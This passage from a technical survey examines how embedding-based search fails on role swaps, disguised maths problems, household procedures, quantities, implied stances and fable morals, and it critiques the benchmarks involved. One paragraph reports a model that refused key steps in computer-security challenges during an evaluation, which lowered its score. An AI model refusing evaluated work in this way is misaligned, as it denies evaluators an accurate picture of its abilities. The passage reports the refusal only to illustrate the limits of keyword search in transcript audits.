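*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) applied the method across more than 275 languages. Given a translation of an English sentence, a model had to decide whether the original sentence or an altered version was closer to it. Negation was consistently the easiest change to detect and role swaps were harder, the reverse of the earlier result, so which error is more common depends on the test. Accuracy over all types of change also fell by 16% on one of the datasets when the altered sentence was part of a paragraph. This matters for search because most documents are longer than a sentence, and one reversed relation changes only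 a small part of their content.

People give much more weight than language models do to who did what to whom. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared "The lawyer saved the author" with its passive form, "The author was saved by the lawyer", and with the reversed sentence, "The author saved the lawyer". Human raters judged the passive more similar to the original. In four language models, including BERT and Llama 2, the internal vectors of the reversed sentence were closer to those of the original. None of the four had gone through contrastive training, so the result describes the models that developers build retrievers from rather than finished retrievers.

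### Training on swapped sentences

If the roles are in the vector but have too little weight, training could increase it. Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, tried this with four encoders, training one version of each on Natural Questions alone and another on a mixture that included hard negatives with swapped roles, negations and reversed spatial relations.

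The second version did worse at ordinary search for every encoder. On a reduced version of BEIR, NDCG@10 fell by 8% to 9% for three small encoders and by 40%, from 0.543 to 0.324, for a larger one. However, the second version clearly lowered the similarity between a sentence and its negated or spatially reversed form, though the improvement for swapped roles was much less clear.

Ralev and colleagues explain the loss geometrically. A vector that has to stay close to everything a text mentions tends towards a sum of those things, and a sum ignores order. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. The team gave both versions the same training time, so the mixed data probably left less time for ordinary questions. The 40% drop is also so much larger than the others that the training recipe may have been a poor fit for that encoder.

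Late interaction, which did better than single vectors on LIMIT and when trained on negation, helps little here. Each word of "cats chase dogs" has a nearly identical match in "dogs chase cats", and the score ignores the order of these matches. In tests by Ralev and colleagues, this scoring rule gave altered sentences almost the same score as identical ones. A small neural network that used the whole grid of word-to-word similarities separated them much better, because the grid shows where the matches occur.

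### Mathematics problems in disguise

Structure can also be the method that solves a problem or the steps of a procedure. In *Retrieved but not ranked*, Rashid and Kellis (2026) tested whether retrievers can find such structure when the wording changes. Their mathematics data come from MathNet, a collection of competition problems. For each of 500 problems, MathNet contains three equivalent versions written by a language model, in easy, medium and hard disguise, and about three decoys that keep most of the wording but change the mathematics.

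One of the problems compares a sum of $n$ square roots with $x$:

$$\sqrt{x-1}+\sqrt{x-2}+\dots+\sqrt{x-n}<x$$

The original problem asks which positive whole numbers $n$ make this inequality true for all real $x \ge n$. The easy version renames $n$ as $m$ and writes the left side with a summation sign. One decoy changes only the "<" in the original to ">". The decoy ranked first with a cosine similarity of 0.860, and the easy version ranked fourth with 0.821.

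The collection has 117,088 items. Hit@k is the share of queries with the right answer among the first k results. In the paper's description of its method, the disguised versions are the queries, but in its worked example and results they are the answers to find.

| Embedding model | Version that counts as right | Hit@1 | Hit@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding | Easy | 12.2% | 97.6% |
| Gemini Embedding | Hard | 0.0% | 55.4% |
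| Qwen3 Embedding 8B | Easy | 8.6% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3 Embedding 8B | Hard | 0.0% | 21.0% |

The models nearly always retrieved the easy version but rarely ranked it first. The hard version was usually missing from Qwen's top ten, so the paper's title, "Retrieved but not ranked", fits the easy version much better.

The zeros can also mislead, because only the definition of a right answer changes from row to row. Each model searches the same collection with the same queries in every row, so its first result for each query is also the same. When the hard version is the target, ranking an easy version first counts as a mistake, even though it is the same problem. The paper's error counts show that Gemini ranked some equivalent version first for about 15% of the queries and Qwen for 10%, whichever version counted as correct. These percentages are a better measure of the retrievers than the fall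 to zero.

A decoy ranked first for 84% of the queries with Gemini and 89% with Qwen, although each problem had about as many equivalent versions as decoys. In 95.2% to 99.8% of the misses, the top-ranked item shared more wording with the query than the right answer did. The test's design partly explains this, since the decoys copy the query's wording and the right answers reword it. But the test shows that when one item matches the query's wording and another matches its mathematics, these models nearly always rank the wording match first.

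Other models fail in the same way. Rashid and Kellis report that 27 embedding models had a Recall@1 below 5% on this task in the original MathNet paper (Alshammari, Wen and colleagues, 2026). This extends the result to many more models, but not to a new kind of test, because the problems and decoys come from the same collection.

### Household tasks

The second test by Rashid and Kellis, which has no planted decoys, uses ALFWorld, a text-based simulation in which an agent carries out household tasks. The collection has 336 trajectories, each a written record of one task with the instruction and every action. They cover six types of task, such as heating something and putting it somewhere. Each of the 118 queries is an instruction, and the retriever should find a trajectory with the same procedure.

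Rashid and Kellis scored the same rankings by three rules. The table shows Hit@1 and the score of a random ranking. MiniLM is a small, older model.

| A right answer has the same type of task and | Random | Qwen | Gemini | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any object | 16.9% | 75.4% | 74.6% | 50.0% |
| a different object | 15.3% | 17.8% | 15.3% | 9.3% |
| a different object and a different container or surface | 14.1% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 6.8% |

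Rashid and Kellis conclude that the models follow literal words, such as the name of the object, instead of the structure of the task. A model that ignored both structure and wording would score at chance, so a score below chance means something makes the models favor wrong answers.

The scores show that the models strongly favour trajectories with the same object as the query, but they are weak evidence that the models miss the procedure. Same-object trajectories stay in the collection and count as wrong. For the query "Place a remote control on the sofa", a trajectory about putting a remote control in an armchair counts as a miss even though it has the right procedure. A retriever that recognised every procedure but ranked matches with the query's object first could therefore score below chance. Removing the same-object trajectories from the collection would give a fairer test. With 118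 queries, Qwen's 11.0% is also only three or four hits fewer than random ranking would give.

### A reranker that only compares wording

Before trying language models, Rashid and Kellis reordered each list of ten candidates with a deliberately crude formula. It averages the share of words that two texts have in common, their similarity letter by letter and the ratio of their lengths. They measured its effect as a share of the possible improvement:

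$$\frac{\text{Hit@1 after}-\text{Hit@1 before}}{\text{Hit@10}-\text{Hit@1 before}}$$

In mathematics, the formula made the easy-version results worse (−9.1% for Gemini's lists and −4.8% for Qwen's), and Hit@1 fell to about 4% for both. When the hard version was the target, Hit@1 could not fall any further. For household tasks that required a different object, the formula closed 26% to 36% of the gap. Hit@1 rose from 17.8% to about 30% for Qwen and from 15.3% to about 36% for Gemini.

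The sign changes because the two tests are built differently. MathNet removes shared wording from the right answers and keeps it in the decoys, so a system that relies on wording does worse than the embeddings alone. The household tasks have no such adjustment, and two instructions to heat something tend to share a verb that indicates the procedure. In a smaller experiment on 40 of the queries, comparing only the verbs reproduced most of the gain, while comparing only the other content words added little.

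Rashid and Kellis recommend this reranker as an easy check on any test of semantic search. If it raises scores, shared words help to identify the right answers, and a retriever can do well without capturing the structure. If it lowers them, the test penalises retrievers for relying on wording, and scores will probably be lower than on ordinary searches.

However, some of the household gain may come from leaving out the trajectory's list of actions. The embedding models compared the short query with the entire trajectory, including this long list, while the crude formula compared the query only with the trajectory's instruction.

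### Language models as rerankers

Rashid and Kellis then prompted three language models to pick the best of the same ten candidates, ignoring shared wording and looking for the same technique or procedure. All three improved the results in both domains, but by very different amounts.

In mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 closed 58% of the gap on Gemini's lists when the easy version was the target, which raised Hit@1 from 12% to about 62%. It closed only 5% when the hard version was the target. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite closed 44% of the gap on the hard version, which still left Hit@1 at only about 25%. GLM-5.2 closed 10% to 18% in mathematics but 69% to 76% on household tasks, where the other two models closed 43% to 59%.

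The scoring may partly explain Haiku's collapse on the hard version. The prompt stated that exactly one candidate was right, but the list often also contained an easy or medium version of the same problem. A model good at recognising equivalence could reasonably choose the clearest version and lose the point. This would also explain why letting Gemini reason first roughly doubled its gains on the easy version but cut its gains on the hard one by a third to a half. Rashid and Kellis noticed that Gemini sometimes picked a candidate it described as "a direct restatement".

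Similarly, in 72% to 88% of the remaining household errors, the language model chose the right procedure but with an object or container that the scoring rule disallowed. The reported gains therefore probably understate how well these models recognise structure.

Some of the gain in mathematics could come from memory, since language models have probably seen famous problems and their solutions in training. Rashid and Kellis compared 57 problems from well-known competitions, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, with the other 443. When Gemini reranked lists from Gemini's own embedding model, the gain was 19.8 points larger on the famous problems (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 33.2). The other five combinations of reranker and embedding model also showed larger gains on famous problems, but their intervals included zero, so only one combination gives clear evidence of memory. A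 Gemini model also wrote the disguised versions of the problems, which may have made them easier for another Gemini model to recognise.

### When better retrieval doesn't help

A chatbot or agent usually retrieves documents to use them in a task. Rashid and Kellis tested DeepSeek-v4-flash, a language model, on 210 of the problems under three conditions: with no extra text, with an equivalent problem and its solution, and with a misleading problem that resembled the query but had a different structure.

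The model solved 67% to 70% of the problems in every condition. Compared with no retrieval, the equivalent problem and its solution led to ten new successes and 13 new failures, while the misleading problem led to eight new successes and 11 new failures. With either perfect or deliberately bad retrieval, the model therefore solved three fewer problems than with none, a difference well within chance.

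Rashid and Kellis's explanation is that the model had almost nothing to gain. About 31% of its answers hit the 32,768-token limit before they were complete. On the 127 problems it finished in all three conditions, it was right 97.6% to 100% of the time, so its score mostly measured whether it finished.

The share of unfinished answers barely changed between conditions, so there was little sign that worked solutions helped by shortening the reasoning. Better retrieval did not help this model on these problems. The experiment provides little evidence about weaker models, or about questions that can't be answered without the missing document. The original MathNet study did report gains of up to 12 points from retrieval by experts.

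### Metres, kilograms and digits

Physical quantities also test whether embeddings follow wording or meaning, without planted decoys or disputes over what counts as the same structure. One metre is 100 centimetres, and 2.5 metres is closer to 3 metres than to 7.5. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) tested whether 24 embedding models reflect such relations. The two models they examined most closely placed "2.5 meters" nearer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters".

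Each model's score measures how well its order of similarities matched the real order of distances, using Kendall's tau scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The best model scored 50.3 and the average was 35.8. That average means the models correctly identified which of two measurements was closer to a third 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger and newer models were not clearly better.

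To find out what the models followed instead, Opitz and Michail compared random numbers by value and by spelling. For 19 of the 24 models, similarity in spelling predicted embedding similarity better than closeness in value did. With the smallest Qwen3 Embedding model, the agreement was 47.6 for spelling and 11.7 for value. This bias can help in a search for a product code or version number, but it hurts in a search for a beam about two metres long.

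Opitz and Michail also tested whether cosine gives too little weight to relevant information in the vectors. They fitted a linear formula that could weight each coordinate separately, but it raised the average agreement on new examples only from 33.4 to 36.4. In contrast, simple classifiers could identify subjects and objects from the vectors with high accuracy. A better scoring rule might therefore recover who chased whom, but capturing quantities probably requires changing the encoder.

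## Why the failures matter when a query states an abstract message

Some queries state an abstract message, meaning a general point, moral, stance or pattern that the right texts convey through specific details without stating it. Someone looking for stories that make a certain point may be unable to name anything in them, because the characters and events can differ completely from one story to the next, whereas someone looking for a beam about two metres long can at least name the beam. A single search for such texts can require all the skills that retrievers lack.

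### What counts as an instance

*Description-Based Text Similarity* (Ravfogel, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the closest existing definition. A description fits a text if it describes some of the text's content and is less specific and less informative than the text. In the paper's example, the text reports that Union cavalry rode into the town square of Greencastle during the Battle of Gettysburg and captured Confederates carrying letters from Richmond. One valid description is "Military personnel thwarting an enemy's attempt to convey vital documents".

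A paraphrase differs from an abstract description because it keeps all the information and works in both directions. A summary leaves out details but still reports the main events in specific terms, including the cavalry and the town. Entailment is too broad, because the text also entails that Greencastle existed during the battle, which does not describe what happened. That statement is less specific than the text, as a description should be, so only the word "describes" rules it out, and Ravfogel and colleagues rely on the ordinary English meaning of that word.

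An abstract message is narrower than a description in that it concerns the point of the whole text, while a description may cover any part of it. It can also be a generalisation, which a single case can illustrate but not prove. For example, a story about one envious toad illustrates the claim that people destroy what they envy. A system that required the text to strictly entail the message would therefore reject fables like this one.

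### The toad, the duck and the essay

Suppose a user searches for "people destroy what they envy rather than share it" in a collection with four texts:

- **Fable:** A toad's pond has dried up, and a duck offers the toad half of hers. That night the toad digs through the bank and lets all the water run out.
- **Reversed story:** A toad's pond has dried up, and the toad asks a duck for half of hers. That night the duck digs through the bank and lets all the water run out.
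- **Happy story:** A toad's pond has dried up, and a duck offers the toad half of hers. That night the toad moves in.
- **Essay:** Envy destroys friendships, and people are happier when they share.

Only the fable shows what the user described. An encoder that registers four topics (envy, destruction, sharing and pond life) would give the query and the essay the same vector, (1,1,1,0). The fable includes pond life but never mentions envy, so its vector would be (0,1,1,1). The table gives each text's cosine with the query for this encoder and then for two better ones.

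| Text | Topics on the surface | Unstated envy added | Refused sharing as a negative sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Reversed story | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Happy story | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Essay | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

With topic matching alone, the essay wins because it uses the query's own vocabulary. The second encoder infers that the toad is envious, but the essay still wins, because the fable also contains a pond that the query does not mention. If a text covers all $m$ topics of a query and $n$ others, all with equal weight, the cosine is

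$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{m+n}}$$

A story with nine such details would score only 0.5 for a query with three topics. Because cosine is symmetric, these extra details lower the score even when the fable entails the query's message, but not the reverse, and the encoder has captured the fable's meaning.

The third encoder handles "rather than" by giving sharing a negative sign in the query and in the two stories where someone refuses to share. This moves the essay, which recommends sharing, below both stories and rules out the happy story. The fable and the reversed story still tie, because in both someone is envious and someone destroys a pond. To separate them, the encoder has to record that the one who destroys the pond is the one who envies it.

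Even with the third encoder, a different essay would score 1.0 again if it argued in general terms that people would rather destroy what they envy than share it. It would score that high because it paraphrases the query, but a user who wants stories has no use for it.

Ravfogel and colleagues describe the same preference in real encoders. For the query "an architect designing a building", a good result would be a sentence about Frank Lloyd Wright and Fallingwater. But conventional models give a higher score to a general sentence about how architects work out a client's requirements.

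### Who searches this way

Social scientists and political analysts look for attitudes that people reveal without stating. One task in *OBLIQ-Bench* (2026), for example, is to find tweets that only imply a stance on a geopolitical conflict. A search that returns only explicit statements gives a biased picture of opinion, because people who state a view may differ from those who hint at it.

Folklorists track motifs, which are striking narrative elements that recur across tales. Thompson's index, the best known, lists 46,248 motifs and sub-motifs. Such indexes take years of reading and remain incomplete. *Automated Motif Indexing on the Arabian Nights* (Alyami and Finlayson, 2026) reports vipers in at least 175 places in the book, while the published index lists 12 pages. A scholar who uses the index to compare how often a motif occurs in different traditions could mistake a gap in the index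 for a difference between cultures.

Auditors of AI systems search transcripts for patterns of behaviour. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, investigated why a model had scored unexpectedly low on a set of computer-security challenges. In some transcripts, the model had refused to carry out key steps. They found a few of these refusals by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but other transcripts contained clear refusals in different words. An auditor who missed these would report that the model could not do something it had refused to try. The example shows the limits of keyword search, but the study did not test whether embeddings would have found the remaining refusals.

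### Training on valid and misleading descriptions

Ravfogel and colleagues tried to teach an encoder the relation directly. They had GPT-3 write five valid and five misleading descriptions for each of about 166,000 Wikipedia sentences. For a sentence about dopamine, a valid description referred to a neurotransmitter found in the brain in high concentrations, and a misleading one placed the neurotransmitter in the stomach. For 14% of the sentences, GPT-3 also wrote more abstract versions of the valid descriptions.

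Like DPR, the new model has two encoders, one for sentences and one for descriptions. For a sentence vector $v_s$, a valid description $v_p$ and a misleading one $v_n$, the main part of the loss was

$$\max\left(0,\;1+\|v_s-v_p\|^2-\|v_s-v_n\|^2\right)$$

The misleading descriptions serve as hard negatives. The loss is zero only when the squared distance from the sentence to the misleading description exceeds the squared distance to the valid one by at least 1. For vectors of length 1, this means the valid description's cosine similarity to the sentence must be higher by at least 0.5.

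For the human evaluation, the team chose 201 descriptions that a person might search for and used them to search 9.55 million Wikipedia sentences. Crowdworkers saw the top five results from the new model mixed with the top five from one of four existing systems, and marked every sentence that matched the description. On average, at least two of three workers accepted 3.89 of the new model's five results, compared with 1.61 to 2.2 for the others.

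In a second test, for each description, the team added sentences that fitted it and sentences that fitted a contradictory description. When ranking only these added sentences, the new model put a wrong one first for 31 of the 201 queries, compared with 53 for E5, the best of the older models. It also missed more of the right sentences than most of its rivals when searching the full collection.

This is good evidence that suitable training can make a single vector far better at matching abstract descriptions, but the test conditions were favourable. GPT-3 wrote the test queries in the same way as the training data, and each query described one sentence rather than the message of a whole text. The model also made the errors seen in earlier sections. A search for the debut novel of a French author returned a sentence about *Eugénie Grandet*, apparently because it contained the words "first published".

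An encoder trained on entailment pairs did so badly in the automatic test that the team left it out of the human evaluation. Entailment training does not seem to be enough for queries that state an abstract message, at least when the training pairs are mostly close rewordings.

In *OBLIQ-IR*, Abdalla, Abdallah and colleagues (2026) later applied the idea to specific kinds of hidden meaning by training a retriever on generated descriptions of properties such as implied stance. Its NDCG@10 on the tweet task was 0.151 before reranking, compared with 0.068 for a Gemini embedding model. They chose the training descriptions to match the benchmark's tasks and do not claim that the gain carries over to other tasks.

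### Facts that the reader has to work out

A text can leave out something much simpler than a moral. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *IMPLIRET*, tested plain questions whose answers depend on one small inference from the document:

| Inference | Question | What the document contains |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Which bag costs \$1,600? | A Prada bag costs \$2,000 and a Gucci bag is 20% cheaper |
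| World knowledge | Who was in the UK? | Lenna was at Big Ben |
| Time | What happened on 6 October? | A message of 13 October mentions something from seven days ago |

A language model wrote the documents as chats and forum posts. Each collection had 1,500 documents, and each question had exactly one right document. Dragon+, a dense model, was the best of six retrievers, with an average NDCG@10 of 14.9. ReasonIR, which had been trained on reasoning questions, scored 13.6, and BM25 scored 12.2.

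These scores are about what a retriever would get by matching names and topics alone. The documents come in groups of 30 that share a speaker or a forum thread, and a retriever that always found the right group but ordered its documents at random would average 15.1 points. The results therefore give almost no evidence that the retrievers detected the unstated facts, though some scored slightly higher on world knowledge, where ReasonIR reached 18.9.

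Rewriting such a question helps little, because the question is already clear and the missing inference is about the document. The fable has the same problem, since its vector has to reflect a moral before anyone searches for it. *RL-Index* (2026) offers one remedy, which is to have a language model write out each document's implied content during indexing so that the retriever can match the query against that as well.

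Taghavi and colleagues also gave language models the documents to read. They scored each reply by the share of the right answer's words that it contained. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 92.7% when given only the right document, 79.6% when that document was among ten, and 55.5% when it was among thirty. GPT-4.1's score fell from 88.1% to 22.9%.

The drop for o4-mini came mostly from questions about time. With thirty documents it still scored about 75% on world knowledge and 76% on arithmetic, but only 15% on time. These models date from spring 2025, so current ones may cope better with thirty short documents. The single-document test is also easier than it looks, because the model was always given the right document and never had to reject a wrong one. *IMPLIRET* uses synthetic texts and one-step inferences, so it tests whether retrievers can make simple inferences at all, but it is a poor guide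 to how often real searches need them.

### Motifs in the Arabian Nights

Motif indexing offers real examples of such queries, written by scholars for their own use. One entry in the index means roughly that what you do to others will be done to you. In the matching passage of the book, a man whips a magic horse, which flies off with him, sets him down on a roof and strikes out his eye with its tail. The passage is about 190 words long and contains none of the words in the entry.

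Alyami and Finlayson chose 200 motifs, searched a modern translation for sentences that might express them, and had annotators judge 58,450 motif-sentence pairs. Only 2,670 were matches. The main test used the matches and an equal number of non-matches, and each system had to classify pairs whose motifs were absent from its training data. For embedding models, a pair counted as a match if its cosine similarity was above a threshold. The table gives F1 scores.

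| System | Plainly expressed | Indirectly expressed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jina embeddings, off the shelf | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| T5 embeddings, off the shelf | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| T5 embeddings, fine-tuned | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted without examples | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

No off-the-shelf embedding model scored better than 0.65. Fine-tuning helped T5 only where the sentence expressed the motif plainly, which suggests the model learned more about wording than about motifs. The language model, which processed the motif and the sentence together, was better in both columns. Its lead over Jina was much smaller on indirect expressions, where the annotators also agreed less.

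The balanced test makes all the systems look more useful than they would be to a folklorist. The book has 45,769 sentences, and the average motif in the study had about 13 known matches. A system that wrongly accepted 1% of the sentences would return about 458 false matches for each motif. An earlier system that searched with BM25 and embeddings and then reranked the results scored 0.36. That score came from lists where most sentences didn't match the motif, so it isn't comparable with those in the table.

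In the search stage of that system, the top 100 results from BM25 included 50% of the known plain expressions but 15% of the indirect ones. The top 100 from an embedding model included 68% of the plain expressions and 60% of the indirect ones. Embeddings therefore have a large advantage over word matching for indirect expressions. The true shares are probably lower for both methods, because both helped to find the known expressions.

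### Evidence of attitudes on Reddit

In *ConceptCarve*, Caplan and Goldwasser (2025) studied searches for evidence of social trends, such as growing frustration with relatives who put personal ambition above traditional family values. They distinguish a shallow gap between query and document, which rewording can close, from an inferential gap, which requires working out what people with a certain attitude would write. What they would write depends on their community. For a trend about relatives who fail to recognise someone's desire for freedom, the evidence concerned personal identity and space among liberals and parental control among conservatives.

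Their system first searches with the trend itself. A language model looks at groups of the retrieved posts, decides which support the trend and which contradict it, and adds kinds of evidence that seem to be missing. It then writes artificial posts of each kind, which become new queries, and the process can repeat. A post's final score is a weighted sum of its similarities to the artificial posts. The system therefore compares each post with other specific posts instead of a general statement, so an essay on the topic loses its advantage.

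The test had 30 trends and six communities. For each combination, ColBERT supplied 2,000 candidate posts to reorder. The table gives the percentage of the top ten posts that counted as evidence.

| System | Evidence in the top ten |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 13.2% |
| RepLLaMA (dense retriever) | 14.1% |
| ColBERT | 26.1% |
| ColBERT with one invented document added to the query | 37.3% |
| ConceptCarve | 41.6% |

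The published precision and recall figures imply that roughly 12% of the candidates were evidence, so BM25 and RepLLaMA were barely better than a random order. Most of the gain over ColBERT came from inventing a document with one call to a language model, and studying the community's real posts added about four points. In a smaller test on the full collection, subtracting similarity to contradictory posts made little difference.

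A language model also supplied the labels, and human annotators agreed with it in only 68% of cases, about as often as they agreed with one another (70%). Some of the advantage may come from one language model writing posts that another would recognise as evidence. The method scales to large collections because it uses about 20,000 tokens per trend, regardless of the number of posts.

### Which story is more alike?

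A search for stories can also start from another story. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which systems had to choose which of two plot summaries was more similar to a third. Similarity depended on the course of action, the outcome and the abstract theme, not on names or settings. In the paper's example, the third summary is about Anna, who loses her purse, and Dan, who finds it and returns it. In one candidate, Brian loses a backpack and finds it himself after an hour. In the other, Alex loses an engagement ring while swimming, and Karen finds it with a magnet and gives it back. The ring story is the right choice because someone else finds the lost item and returns it.

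Random guessing scores 50%. Three embedding models that the organisers ran as baselines scored between 58.5% and 66.8%, and the best embedding entry scored 72.0%. That entry used a language model to reduce each summary to its course of action before embedding it, which removed much of the detail that would otherwise affect the cosine similarity. The best system that compared the stories directly, also built on a language model, scored 78.0%.

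The six-point gap probably understates the advantage of direct comparison, because Hatzel and colleagues kept only cases on which two commercial language models had disagreed. Exactly one model was right in each case, so their average accuracy on these cases was fixed at 50%. Before this filtering, language models had done very well on the task without being given examples.

The labels also limit what anyone can conclude. The organisers estimate that at most 89% of them are right and that a single annotator is right 78% of the time, which matches the winning system's accuracy. Annotators marked the abstract theme as important in 98.6% of cases, so the data are little help in separating theme from plot. Embeddings that did better on the task also tended to place stories of the same genre close together, so it is unclear how much of their success came from genre.

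### Reading a fable for its moral

A language model has to understand a fable's moral to write it down for an index or to judge the fable as a search result. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having models choose the moral of each of 709 fables, mostly from the Western tradition, from five options. In one fable, a crane pulls a bone from a wolf's throat and asks for the promised reward, and the wolf replies that getting her head back unharmed is reward enough. The right answer is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked".

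Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 84.8%, and GPT-4o scored 84.0%. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 28% and 47%. The most common mistake for nearly every model was choosing a moral that GPT-4o had written from only the opening of the story. Such a moral fits the characters and their situation but doesn't reflect the ending, where the point of a fable usually becomes clear.

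Models have probably seen many of these fables along with their morals. Replacing the characters lowered GPT-4o's score by only two points, so it was not simply linking particular animals to morals. It may still have recognised the plots. Combining this change with misleading adjectives and empty phrases such as "A fact is a fact" lowered the score to 71.7%.

Choosing the best of five morals is also easier than judging one moral alone, and search is closer to the second task. When Marcuzzo and colleagues asked whether each moral was true or false separately, Claude marked 92% of the right ones as true, but also about a fifth of the wrong ones. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but in a large collection even a much lower error rate would fill the results with stories that have a different moral.

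Automatic similarity measures are a poor substitute for annotators' judgments of how well a moral fits a fable. When annotators rated morals written by three language models, their ratings correlated at only 0.28 to 0.35 with BERTScore, which uses embeddings to measure how similar a moral is to the original one. A fable can support several good morals, and a good one may share little wording with the original.

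## Can search find what a reading model can recognise?

A language model that can match fables to their morals can help someone searching for a moral only if the search has already retrieved the right fable. Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab built *OBLIQ-Bench* to measure how often search retrieves the right documents. They call its queries oblique because the right documents share a property that their wording hardly reveals, such as an implied stance or the idea behind a proof. In the earlier test by Taghavi and colleagues, the questions were plain and meaning was implied only in the documents.

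### Finding and recognising

Tchuindjo and colleagues define a retrieval-verification gap for each task:

$$\text{gap}=V-R$$

Here $V$ is the best NDCG@10 score of a language model that reads the query and the candidate documents together, and $R$ is the best NDCG@10 score of a search system that can handle the whole collection. A large gap means that the language model can recognise the right documents but the search system does not return them. If $V$ is low as well, the documents are hard to recognise, and better search would help less.

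To estimate $V$, they used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI reasoning model. Having it read a whole collection for every query would cost too much, so they gathered about 300 candidates from three embedding models and added any known answers those models had missed. GPT-5.2 then ranked the candidates in random batches of 20, and the top four from each batch went on to the next round. With 300 candidates, this takes 15 calls in the first round, three in the second and one in the last.

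Adding the answers to the pool removes the effect of the search from $V$. If an answer still ranks low, it is because GPT-5.2 ranked other documents above it. The score is a rough upper limit on how well GPT-5.2 could rank results from any search system, because real candidate lists miss some answers and the full collection contains many more wrong documents. The task is still not trivial, since a random order of 300 candidates with one right answer would score only about 0.015. In the LIMIT+ reranking test, by contrast, some lists had far more right answers than wrong ones.

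### Five collections

| Task | What a query looks for | Queries | Documents | Answers per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | Tweets that imply a certain stance on a conflict | 281 | 72,122 | 11.7 |
| Chatbot failures | Conversations in which a chatbot fails in a certain way | 40 | 507,729 | 28.9 |
| Mathematics | Problems with the same key idea as a given problem | 151 | 3,508 | 10.7 |
| Writing style | Passages from other articles by the author of a given passage | 512 | 10,389 | 9.0 |
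| Hearings | One exchange in the US Congress that someone vaguely remembers | 254 | 213,650 | 1.0 |

One query is for tweets that implicitly link rising energy costs to fighting overseas and blocked shipping routes. One matching tweet is a complaint to a pet shop that 24 tins of dog food have gone up from £30.99 to £37.79. The writer asks whether the tins come through the Strait of Hormuz. A tweet explaining that disruption in the strait could push up world prices doesn't match, because it states the link openly.

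One mathematics query is about drawing balls from an urn until three white ones come up in a row. A problem about a random walk is a correct result because the same idea solves it, while another problem about balls and urns is incorrect. A retriever that matches topics would choose the wrong result in both examples.

Language models labelled three of the collections. In the tweet collection, only the 7,918 tweets that imply a stance can be correct answers, and tweets that state a stance explicitly and news serve as distractors. GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, described what each of the 7,918 tweets implied, grouped the descriptions into themes, and wrote a query for each theme without reusing the tweets' words. For chatbot failures, a smaller model read all 507,729 conversations and flagged 14,743, and GPT-5 sorted the failures into types and wrote the queries. For mathematics, GPT-5 read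 each problem with its solution and summarised the key idea in at most 20 words. These summaries, which the benchmark calls fingerprints, determined which problems belong together, but the search systems receive only the problems.

The other two tasks don't rely on a model to judge relevance. The writing-style passages come from 64 researchers who post about unrelated subjects, and an answer is right if the same person wrote it and the query passage. For the hearings, the only right answer is the passage that a language model rewrote to make the query. The query reads like a forum post by someone trying to remember the passage, with no names or dates and sometimes a false detail.

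### How large the gap is

Tchuindjo and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 as a reader with seven search systems. The strongest embedding model overall was Google's Gemini Embedding 2. Two further systems combined it with GPT-5.2. In one, GPT-5.2 rewrote the query once before the search. The other was an agent in which GPT-5.2 wrote a query, read the top 25 results, picked out promising ones, took notes and searched again, for four rounds in all. The table gives NDCG@10.

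| Task | Gemini Embedding 2 | Query rewriter | Agent | GPT-5.2 as reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.132 | 0.139 | 0.215 | 0.436 |
| Chatbot failures | 0.097 | 0.095 | 0.113 | 0.431 |
| Mathematics | 0.147 | 0.185 | 0.207 | 0.329 |
| Writing style | 0.164 | 0.018 | 0.061 | 0.515 |
| Hearings | 0.059 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 0.913 |

For the first three tasks, these scores use extended labels, which add relevant documents that the original labelling missed. A model found them by judging the top ten results of the embedding models and the reader. On tweets, the extension raised Gemini's score from 0.068 to 0.132, so the original labels were far from complete. Relevant documents that only the agent found may still count as wrong.

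The gap is 0.73 for hearings, 0.35 for writing style, 0.32 for chatbot failures, 0.22 for tweets and 0.12 for mathematics. The team repeatedly resampled the queries and recalculated the gaps to check that a few unusual queries were not responsible. With the original labels, the 95% interval was 0.677 to 0.780 for hearings and 0.085 to 0.145 for mathematics. A few of the resampled averages don't match the published scores. For example, the reader's lead over Gemini on mathematics is 0.121 in the resampling but 0.182 in the table, though the reader is ahead in both.

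Mathematics has the smallest gap partly because the reading model also does poorly there. To see that two problems share a key idea, GPT-5.2 first has to work out how to solve them. When it was given the solutions, its score rose from 0.329 to 0.473. A better search system would not fix this unless it also had the solutions or could work them out.

### When another search helps

The agent does best on tweets and hearings, where different wordings can lead to the same document. People may imply a stance in a tweet through a joke, a complaint or a rhetorical question, and the agent can search for each in turn. For a hearing, it can guess the official terms behind a vague recollection and use its notes to improve its guesses in the next round.

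On hearings, the agent had the right passage in its top ten for 47 of 254 queries, or 18.5%. Its Recall@100 was also 18.5%, so looking further down the results found no more. Its NDCG@10 was 0.183, almost as high as its recall, which means the passage nearly always ranked first when the agent found it. The agent therefore had little trouble recognising the passage, but its searches didn't return it for the other 207 queries. Searching again did help, since Gemini alone had the passage in its top 100 for only 32 queries.

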